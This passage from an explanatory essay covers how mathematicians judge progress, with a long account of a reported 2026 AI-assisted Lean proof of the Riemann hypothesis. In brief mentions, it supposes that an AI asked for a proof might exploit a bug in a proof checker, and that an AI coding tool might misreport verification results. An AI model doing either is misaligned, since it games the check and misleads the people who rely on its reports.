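The record bound on gaps between primes stood at 246 for twelve years. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it by the smallest possible step and wrote that her method could lower it further with more time and computing power. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), Axiom Math used her ideas to reach 212 within three days, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then reached 186. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* also reports that AI companies announced stronger bounds within days, without giving figures.

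Mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, down from an earlier bound of 70 million. That drop covers more than 99.999 percent of the distance to 2, the gap in the twin prime conjecture, but it doesn't measure how close the conjecture is to being proved, because the method behind these bounds can't reach 2. Even if mathematicians assume a strong unproved conjecture about how evenly primes are spread, the method only lowers the bound to 6.

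These proofs can't get below a gap of 6 because of the parity problem. They use sieves, which estimate how many numbers are left after removing the multiples of small primes. Sieves cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. Every prime above 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of 6, so the candidates are 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and so on, with gaps of 2 and 4 in turn. If, beyond some point, these candidates alternated between an odd and an even number of prime factors, two neighboring candidates could never both be prime, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. Primes beyond that point could then differ by 6, but not by 2 or 4. A sieve would give the same estimates in that case as it does for the actual numbers, so it can't prove that gaps of 2 or 4 keep occurring.

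The shrinking bound is therefore good evidence that the method is improving. But a proof of the twin prime conjecture would require getting around the parity problem, and the bound doesn't measure how close anyone is to doing that.

### Equivalent statements and conditional results

Mathematicians also learn how a problem is connected to others. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula that turns one complex number (a point on a plane) into another. The hypothesis is that every point where the result is zero, apart from some easily understood ones, lies on a single vertical line. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate.

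In *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis* (2002), Jeffrey Lagarias restated the Riemann hypothesis in terms of ordinary arithmetic. For a positive whole number *n*, let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to no more than *H* + e^*H* × ln *H*. For 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32. Anyone with a calculator can check this case, but proving that the limit holds for every *n* is exactly as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

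Restating a problem may bring it to the attention of people with different tools. It can also look like progress when there has been none. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee had the company's model Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis. It generated more than 600 approaches, of which 106 survived review as consistent fragments. Alpöge and Furman (2026) report in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that these fragments included known theorems in new words, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, and numerical checks that proved nothing.

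Conditional results are theorems that assume an unproved conjecture. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be fast if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that is fast without that assumption. Their result confirmed a consequence of the hypothesis, which is slight evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it did not bring a proof closer.

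Such results do show how much depends on a conjecture. That may attract people to the problem, although its fame can also put them off. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the Riemann hypothesis as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it.

### Three barriers to settling P versus NP

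P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves very large sudokus. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Much of what they have learned about the question is that certain methods cannot answer it.

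In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay identified the first barrier, relativization. They imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that instantly answers one type of question, and found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. As a result, the classic way to prove that a problem is hard can't prove P ≠ NP by itself. That method is to simulate every fast program in turn and construct a problem on which each of them fails. The simulation still works if all the programs can consult the same oracle, so a proof that P ≠ NP using only this method would also apply to the oracle with which P equals NP.

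Researchers then turned to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They tried to find a property that no small circuit's output has, and show that the answers to some NP problem do have it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the successful proofs of this type, which they called natural proofs, used properties that are easy to test for and that most random functions have. A test for such a property would distinguish random functions from the output of small circuits. Good ciphers are small circuits whose output looks random, so the test would break them. If strong enough ciphers exist, no natural proof can show that P ≠ NP.

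The third barrier is algebrization. Around 1990 several researchers proved new theorems by turning logical formulas into polynomials. Some of these theorems fail when computers have certain oracles, so the technique got around relativization. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson allowed the oracles to answer questions about polynomials too. They found one such oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't, so the technique isn't enough by itself either.

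Barrier results save people from spending years on a method that cannot work, and they show what a successful proof would need. In 2010 Ryan Williams used an argument that gets around all three barriers to prove a separation between two classes of problems, though a much weaker one than P versus NP would require. But a barrier usually suggests that a proof is further away than people had believed. Someone who hoped in 1974 to settle P versus NP by simulating programs was further from success than they thought. Nobody can calculate what share of the possible methods these barriers exclude, because no list of possible methods exists.

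### Misleading calculations

If a conjecture is about all whole numbers, a computer can test it on a great many of them. In 1897, Franz Mertens tested one by hand for numbers up to 10,000. It uses a score for each number. A number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise, it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The scores of the numbers from 1 to 10 add up to −1. Mertens conjectured that the total for the numbers up to *n* is always closer to zero than √*n*, which is about 3.16 when *n* is 10. Computers have since checked this up to 10^16, and beyond the first 200 numbers the total's distance from zero stayed below 60 percent of √*n*.

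The conjecture is false. In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985), Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the total must eventually exceed the limit, but they could not say where. The total behaves like the sum of many waves of different lengths. These waves usually partly cancel, and enough of them peak together only at extraordinarily large numbers. Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showed in 2006 that the first failure occurs below e^(1.59 × 10^40), a number with more than 10^39 digits.

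The count of primes is similarly misleading. Around a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, and the logarithmic integral adds up these densities to estimate the number of primes below *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is only about 38,000 too high. It has also been too high in every other comparison with an actual count. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the error changes sign infinitely often, so the estimate must be too low for some larger *x*.

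Carter Bays and Richard Hudson calculated in 2000 that the estimate becomes too low near 1.4 × 10^316, though this could first happen earlier. Littlewood's proof suggests why nobody has seen it. Relative to the estimate's usual error, the swings that make the estimate too low grow about as fast as ln ln ln *x*, which is 1.3 at 10^19 and only 1.9 at 10^316. A trillion examples are weak evidence for the conjecture if the effect that would refute it grows this slowly.

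Calculation that finds no counterexample is stronger evidence that a conjecture is true when theory suggests that one should turn up early. In either case, it doesn't indicate when someone will prove the conjecture.

### Polls on P versus NP

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers three times, beginning with *The P=?NP Poll* (2002).

| Year | Respondents | Believed P ≠ NP | Expected an answer before 2100 |
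|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 62% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 53% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 66% |

Most of the apparent jump in researchers' confidence that P ≠ NP comes from more of them taking a side. In 2002, 22 people gave no opinion and nine thought that P equals NP. Among those who chose between the two, 87 percent already believed P ≠ NP, almost the same as in 2019.

The respondents agreed much less about when the answer would come. In 2002, five people expected it before 2010 and another 12 during the 2010s, and all 17 were wrong. Respondents were also volunteers, and people who enjoy such questions may not be typical. The polls are a good record of what researchers believe, but before trusting their dates, one would want evidence that researchers had correctly predicted when earlier proofs would come.

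### How long conjectures stay open

Forecasters can also ignore the details of a problem and look at how long similar problems took. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), by Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, fits its data to a model in which an open conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, for an average wait of 100 years. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that half were solved within about 117 years, or a chance of about 0.6 percent per year.

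In both models, a conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year stays the same however old it is, so a problem that has been open for 150 years is no closer to a solution than one posed last week. The models imply that 19 to 37 percent of conjectures would still be open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so it is not especially unusual that the hypothesis is still open.

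Both data sets favor famous problems, and a conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes famous. The yearly rate may also change. Hisano and Sornette warn that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern, and they doubt that the data support any meaningful forecast. A past rate is useful only if the people or machines working on the problem are about as capable as those who worked on the earlier ones.

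### The Riemann hypothesis before its proof

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, so these signs can be compared with the outcome. According to the paper Claude wrote about its August result, Riemann called the hypothesis "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely) and set aside the search for a proof because he did not need one for his purpose. By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked by computer that more than 12 trillion zeros lie on the critical line.

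The closest thing to a measure of progress on the Riemann hypothesis was the share of zeros that mathematicians had proved to be on the critical line. Lamzouri's *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) and Alpöge and Furman give the main steps.

| Year | Who | Proved to lie on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | G. H. Hardy | Infinitely many zeros |
| 1942 | Atle Selberg | Some fixed share above zero |
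| 1974 | Norman Levinson | More than 1/3 |
| 1989 | Brian Conrey | More than 2/5 |
| 2020 | Kyle Pratt and colleagues | At least 5/12, or about 41.6% |
| August 2026 | Claude | At least 67.2% |

From 1974 to 2020, the share rose by about 0.18 percentage points a year, a rate at which it would have reached 100 percent around 2340. Claude then added more than 25 points at once.

A small example shows how the August argument works. Any zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Suppose there are 600 zeros in total. If each zero on the line counts as 1 and each off-line pair counts as 2, the counts add up to 600. The primes also limit the sum of the squares of these counts, which for 600 zeros can be at most 800. With *p* pairs, that sum is (600 − 2*p*) + 4*p*, or 600 + 2*p*. So there are at most 100 pairs, and at least 400 zeros, or two-thirds, are on the line. The real proof uses a large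 matrix to handle how zeros affect each other, and a refinement raises two-thirds to 67.2 percent.

Hugh Montgomery had found the same fraction in 1973, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, and he counted zeros that don't coincide with others. Later mathematicians removed the assumption from part of his argument, and Claude combined their work with an idea Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Others soon built on the result. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites a preprint that claims 79.62 percent.

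Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said that the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That expectation was reasonable because, as Alpöge and Furman point out, the facts behind the argument are also true of some relatives of the zeta function that have zeros off the line. If those facts were enough to prove the hypothesis, they would also prove a false statement about the relatives. Baker, Gill and Solovay had used the same reasoning with their oracles.

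Even a proof that 100 percent of the zeros lie on the line would not have been enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the number of exceptions grew as the square root of the number of zeros, there would be a million exceptions among the first trillion zeros. The share on the line would approach 100 percent while the number of exceptions grew without limit.

Connes's *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that the hypothesis was still open for the whole numbers in February 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. A day later, it had passed all the computer checks described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His note, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the argument to one by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where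 polynomials take the place of whole numbers. André Weil had proved the hypothesis for function fields in the 1940s.

Anthropic's forecast about the August techniques appears to have been right, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that a proof was far off. For about 80 years, mathematicians had been able to use the solved version for function fields as a guide to a useful approach, but not to predict when a proof would come.

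Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and they were right. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes his proof as a combination of ideas from different settings. This may fit Tao's second possibility, but that is hard to judge before people have understood the proof.

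The dates they predicted were far too late. According to thezvi, Tao said "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, also reports that he expected no solution before then. As late as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s, and just before it appeared they predicted one around 2035. A few people did better, including Matt Schwartz, who won $200 on a bet, made in December 2024, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

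The historical rates did no better, since they implied a chance of about 1 percent or less for 2026. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". The rates from Hisano and Sornette and from AI Impacts imply a 40-day chance of 0.06 to 0.11 percent, so Claude's figure would have been reasonable in an ordinary year for mathematics.

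But in 2026, AI systems were solving one long-standing problem after another. thezvi writes that the proof changed his expectations little because those earlier results had already changed them. Those results were better evidence about timing than the share of zeros on the line, because they concerned the solvers' ability, but they didn't indicate that a proof would come in November. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends with the proof 41 days later.

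Within a week of the announcement, traders on prediction markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Nothing about P versus NP had changed, and all three barriers remained. The traders were betting that a system capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis could also get around them. thezvi called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5 percent had been too low.

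## How do mathematicians judge proofs and research programs?

A journal sends a new proof to one or more referees, who seldom check every line. They concentrate on steps that look likely to fail, test the claims on examples they know, and ask the author about anything they can't follow. If the theorem matters, other mathematicians then study it and build on it, and they may discover a serious mistake when their results contradict each other.

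Famous proofs get careful readers quickly, but obscure ones may wait much longer. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and within months questions from a referee, Nicholas Katz, had exposed a gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published a counterexample to a theorem published several years earlier by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky. Nobody pointed to the faulty step, and Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013, by which time he was a prominent advocate of having computers check proofs.

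### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Sometimes experts read a proof and still cannot agree whether it is correct. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30, so *c* is about 30^1.43. The conjecture is that for any fixed exponent above 1, only finitely many sums have a *c* larger than the product raised to that exponent.

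Mochizuki's proof depends on a large theory of his own, which few others could follow. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto. Their report, *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture*, objects to one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where Mochizuki compares sizes measured in several copies of the number line. Scholze and Stix argued that anyone who keeps track of how the copies correspond has to allow for so much error that the resulting inequality is useless. Mochizuki replied that they had treated copies as identical when his theory must keep them apart.

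A Kyoto journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle still called abc a conjecture. In 2024 Kirti Joshi claimed to have repaired the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected his claim. The dispute was still unresolved in October 2025, when Mochizuki wrote that Lean might be the only way to free the question from social and political pressures.

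Publication in a journal did not settle whether Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is correct. People who cannot read the papers have to rely on experts, and here the experts disagree. But Scholze and Stix objected to a specific step, and an author who wants others to accept a proof has to be able to explain such a step to a competent reader who doubts it.

### Formal proof

In a formal proof, the author has to write out every definition and inference. A small program called the kernel checks each inference against a few logical rules and rejects the proof if a step is missing.

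Scholze asked for such a check of his own work in December 2020. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis (the mathematics of limits and continuous change) on new foundations, and everything depended on one theorem whose proof he did not fully trust. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who translated the proof into Lean in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They confirmed the part that worried Scholze most within half a year, and the whole proof in July 2022. They also found a simpler substitute for one of its more difficult parts.

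The volunteers formalizing Scholze's proof could ask him about any step they didn't understand, and he supplied the missing detail. Anyone formalizing Mochizuki's proof would need the same help from Mochizuki with Corollary 3.12, where his critics say the explanation is missing.

People who formalize a proof by hand usually understand it already. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem that began with a blueprint, a map of the proof's statements and how they depend on each other. Volunteers then formalized the statements one at a time. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came before people understood the argument.

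### Checking the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. A zero to the right of the critical line would make a certain weighted sum over the primes exceed a ceiling. The hard part of the proof shows that there are arbitrarily large numbers *Y* for which the sum stays below that ceiling all the way from *Y* to *Y*^1.5. So no zero lies to the right of the line, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

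Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, used these questions to check Alpöge's proof.

| Question | What could go wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the famous problem? | It could be weaker, or about something else | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement |
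| Does the code compile? | Files could be missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It could prove a different one under the same name | Two independent tools compared the statements |
| Is the proof valid? | The checker could have a bug | Several independently written checkers examined it |

Errors in the statement are easy to miss. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. A team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion did not correspond to the accompanying paper,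 but according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check in this respect because its formal statement is short. It only has to specify the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, and exempt the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean requires a value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement in Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his argument.

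The checkers themselves also had bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became good at finding bugs during 2026, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some feared that an AI system asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen one do this unless somebody told it to, but he wrote a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Some program still has to check con-leche's own proof, so running several checkers written by different people remains useful.

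*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and that another checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof.

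Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Alpöge's employer. If the tool had misreported the results, both men could have made the same mistake. But they published what others need to repeat their checks, and dozens of other people had already produced the same exported file.

Rubinstein (2026) adds in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof on November 25. Its compact version has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. By the next day, all six kernels that Rubinstein ran had accepted it.

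The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a slower procedure. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so nobody can win the prize before late 2028. In the two disputed cases, Mochizuki had a journal's approval but could not convince most experts, while Alpöge convinced most experts within days without submitting a paper.

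### Does a proof count as progress if nobody understands it?

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that producing theorems is only one way of doing so. His example was the four color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a great many cases. Thurston thought people were uneasy with this proof because it didn't help them understand why the theorem was true, and that doubt about the result had little to do with it.

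By Thurston's standard, the Riemann proof contributed very little on the day of its release. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it almost certainly correct but said that no human understood it yet. That included Alpöge, who warned in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

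James Maynard, whose work on gaps between primes appeared earlier, said on the first day that he was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct, provided that the Lean code proved the intended statement. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes both. Conrad had a personal reason to be annoyed, because his former student Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a rival proof and released an unfinished draft the same day. But Andrew Granville also thought Alpöge should have explained the argument better before releasing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. All three could be right, because Maynard was judging whether the theorem was true and the other two were judging how Alpöge had treated his colleagues.

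De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. By that definition, the Lean files are not yet a proof. This seems to me a question about how to use the word "proof", and the practical question is what people can do with the files.

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician who works on formal proof, offers a way to answer that in *Understanding Proofs* (2008) by treating understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in a missing step, say which assumptions matter, and adapt the method to a related problem. These abilities can be tested, and by late November people had acquired only some of them. Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from several AI models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 further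 claims, but proves none of those claims outright.

In *There's More to Mathematics Than Rigour and Proofs*, Terence Tao describes three stages in learning mathematics. Students begin with loose intuition, then learn to argue rigorously, and finally return to intuition, which they can now turn into a rigorous argument when needed. A proof written in Lean has the rigor of the second stage, but mathematicians need the intuition of the third to guess what to try next.

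Even the length of the argument was unclear. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Sernau's much shorter version suggests that most of the original was unnecessary.

There is a good case that a verified theorem is progress even if nobody understands the proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof confirms them at once. For example, Leonhard Euler found 65 whole numbers that cannot be written as *ab* + *bc* + *ca* with *a*, *b* and *c* all positive and different. In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that at most two more exist, and that none do if the generalized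 Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the version Weinberger needed, so Euler's list is complete, and people can rely on it without reading the Lean code.

Other results remain conditional. For some primes *p*, such as 7, the decimal expansion of 1/*p* repeats only after *p* − 1 digits. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that there are infinitely many such primes, assuming a broader form of the hypothesis than the one in the Lean files. Alpöge expects his method to extend to a broader form, according to the note that thezvi quotes. Extending it would also be a good test of whether people understand the method.

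Thurston's standard is therefore too narrow if it leaves out results like the completion of Euler's list. But nearly all mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it was true changed few minds. They had hoped to learn new methods from a proof, which they could do only if they understood it.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize mathematics but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

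### The Langlands program

Mathematicians also judge research programs, which are groups of conjectures and methods that can take decades to work out. They cannot check a program the way they check a proof, so they look at what it produces along the way. Good signs include solutions to old problems that the program did not set out to solve, links between distant areas, predictions that someone later proves, and tools that outsiders adopt.

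The Langlands program began in 1967, when Robert Langlands, then 30, sent André Weil a 17-page handwritten letter. He proposed a deep connection between polynomial equations and automorphic forms, which are functions with an unusual amount of symmetry. Mathematicians already knew some examples. Take the equation *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*². For a prime *p*, count the pairs *x* and *y* between 0 and *p* − 1 for which both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Then multiply out the infinite product

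*q* × (1 − *q*)²(1 − *q*^11)² × (1 − *q*²)²(1 − *q*^22)² × (1 − *q*³)²(1 − *q*^33)² × …

and look at the number in front of *q*^*p*.

| Prime *p* | Solutions | *p* minus solutions | Number in front of *q*^*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

Martin Eichler proved in 1954 that the last two columns agree for every prime. Langlands conjectured that similar matches exist for a vast range of equations and functions.

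The program's most famous by-product is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been open for more than 350 years. Wiles proved it by showing that a large family of equations like the one above have matching functions. He started from a case of Langlands's conjectures that Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved around 1980.

Other predictions took much longer to prove than Langlands expected. To compare different kinds of automorphic forms, he needed an identity, later called the fundamental lemma, that he thought would be routine to prove. For decades, mathematicians proved theorems that assumed it. Ngô Bảo Châu proved it in 2008, using geometry that nobody had at first associated with the problem.

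In the 1980s and 1990s, mathematicians developed a geometric version of the program in which curved surfaces replace whole numbers. Alexander Beilinson and Vladimir Drinfeld hoped for an exact match between two large collections of objects attached to a surface. The simplest version turned out to be false, and in 2012 Dima Arinkin and Dennis Gaitsgory proposed a corrected one. In 2024 Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues posted a proof in five papers totaling roughly 800 pages.

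That proof is strong evidence that the geometric program was worth pursuing, but it doesn't prove Langlands's original conjectures about numbers, most of which remain open. The correction also makes the success a little less impressive as a prediction, because mathematicians who can revise a conjecture whenever it fails are more likely to end up with a true one. But they revised this one once, 12 years before the proof, and the new version was precise enough that it could have been disproved.

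The tools of the Langlands program have also spread. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists algebraic objects attached to automorphic forms, which are central to the program, among the ingredients of Alpöge's argument. None of this establishes how reliable the four signs are in general. The Langlands program is famous because it succeeded, and a fair test must also include programs that looked equally promising but produced little.

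### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

One such program showed many of these signs while its standards of proof declined. From about 1885, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and other Italian mathematicians studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. By 1914 Castelnuovo and Enriques had sorted these surfaces into a few broad classes, and later mathematicians confirmed most of that classification with modern methods.

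The group relied heavily on geometric intuition and increasingly published arguments that outsiders could not check. In 1946 Francesco Severi, by then the school's leading figure, claimed to prove that a surface defined by an equation of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Others later found surfaces with more, and in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65, which is the maximum. In 1968 David Mumford disproved another of Severi's claims, about how points on a surface relate to each other.

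By the 1930s, readers could not easily tell which of the Italian school's theorems to trust. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, wrote a book surveying the school's results and became so dissatisfied with the proofs that he spent much of his career rebuilding the subject on algebra. Weil and Alexander Grothendieck also built new foundations. Many of the Italians' results were correct, but it took other mathematicians decades to determine which ones.

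### Speculation and taste

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used the Italian school as a warning in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993). Physicists were suggesting exciting new mathematics without proofs, and Jaffe and Quinn wanted to welcome such speculation without letting it pass for established fact. They proposed that authors clearly label conjectural work, and that whoever later supplies a proof should receive much of the credit. Otherwise, they argued, a vague claim can discourage others from completing the work, since those who did would get little credit for it. They cited some of Thurston's work as an example of this.

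Thurston wrote his 1994 essay in reply. In the 1970s he had proved many theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), and soon afterward people began to leave the field. He thought his papers were hard to learn from and made it look as though he was finishing everything off. When he moved to three-dimensional geometry, he put more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that field grew. Michael Atiyah, another of the many mathematicians who replied, worried that strict rules would discourage bold ideas.

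The two sides disagreed less than it may seem. Nobody mistook Langlands's letter for a theorem, because he presented it as speculation. Severi presented guesses as theorems, and Jaffe and Quinn's labels would have prevented much of the confusion. Labels would not have helped with the problem Thurston described, because he had proved his theorems about foliations. By 2026, the debate had shifted from the unproved insights of 1993 to a proof that didn't help mathematicians understand the result.

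In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists about twenty things that people may mean by the phrase, including solving a major problem, finding a useful technique, explaining a subject well and having good taste in problems. He doubts that any single ranking can combine them, but he suggests that work that is good in one way often leads to work that is good in others. His main example is Endre Szemerédi's 1975 theorem that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Mathematicians later found very different proofs, which linked separate fields. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used ideas from several of these proofs to show that the primes also contain evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, such as the five-term sequence 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

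Tao's example is persuasive, but he chose it with hindsight. To use his idea as a forecast, people would have to agree early on which work is good. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein have studied whether they do. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), they asked 255 mathematicians to rate how well 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read. The ratings fell along four main dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Mathematicians who called a proof beautiful were not especially likely to call it simple.

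In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate the same proof and found that they disagreed widely on all four dimensions. The study covered only one proof, and mathematicians might agree more about an outstanding or terrible one. Still, if mathematicians disagree about the qualities of a finished proof they can all read, a funding panel should be cautious about treating one expert's enthusiasm for an unfinished program as the view of the field.

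## Can philosophy tell whether it is making progress?

Philosophers have no way to settle their largest questions that compares with proof in mathematics. Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, even if they disagree about whether it is beautiful or useful. A poll of mathematicians about P versus NP collects guesses about something a proof could later decide, but few philosophers polled about free will expect a later result to show who was right.

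One sign of progress they can still look for is growing agreement. David Chalmers uses it in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?*, where he grants that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. His big questions include how the mind is related to the body, whether there is a god, whether we have free will and what the basic principles of morality are. He defines convergence as an increase over time in how far philosophers agree on an answer, and he calls it large if it matches what mathematics and the natural sciences achieved on their own big questions over the same period. His argument has two premises:

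1. Philosophers have not converged to a large extent on the big questions.
2. If they have not converged to a large extent, they have not converged to a large extent on the truth.

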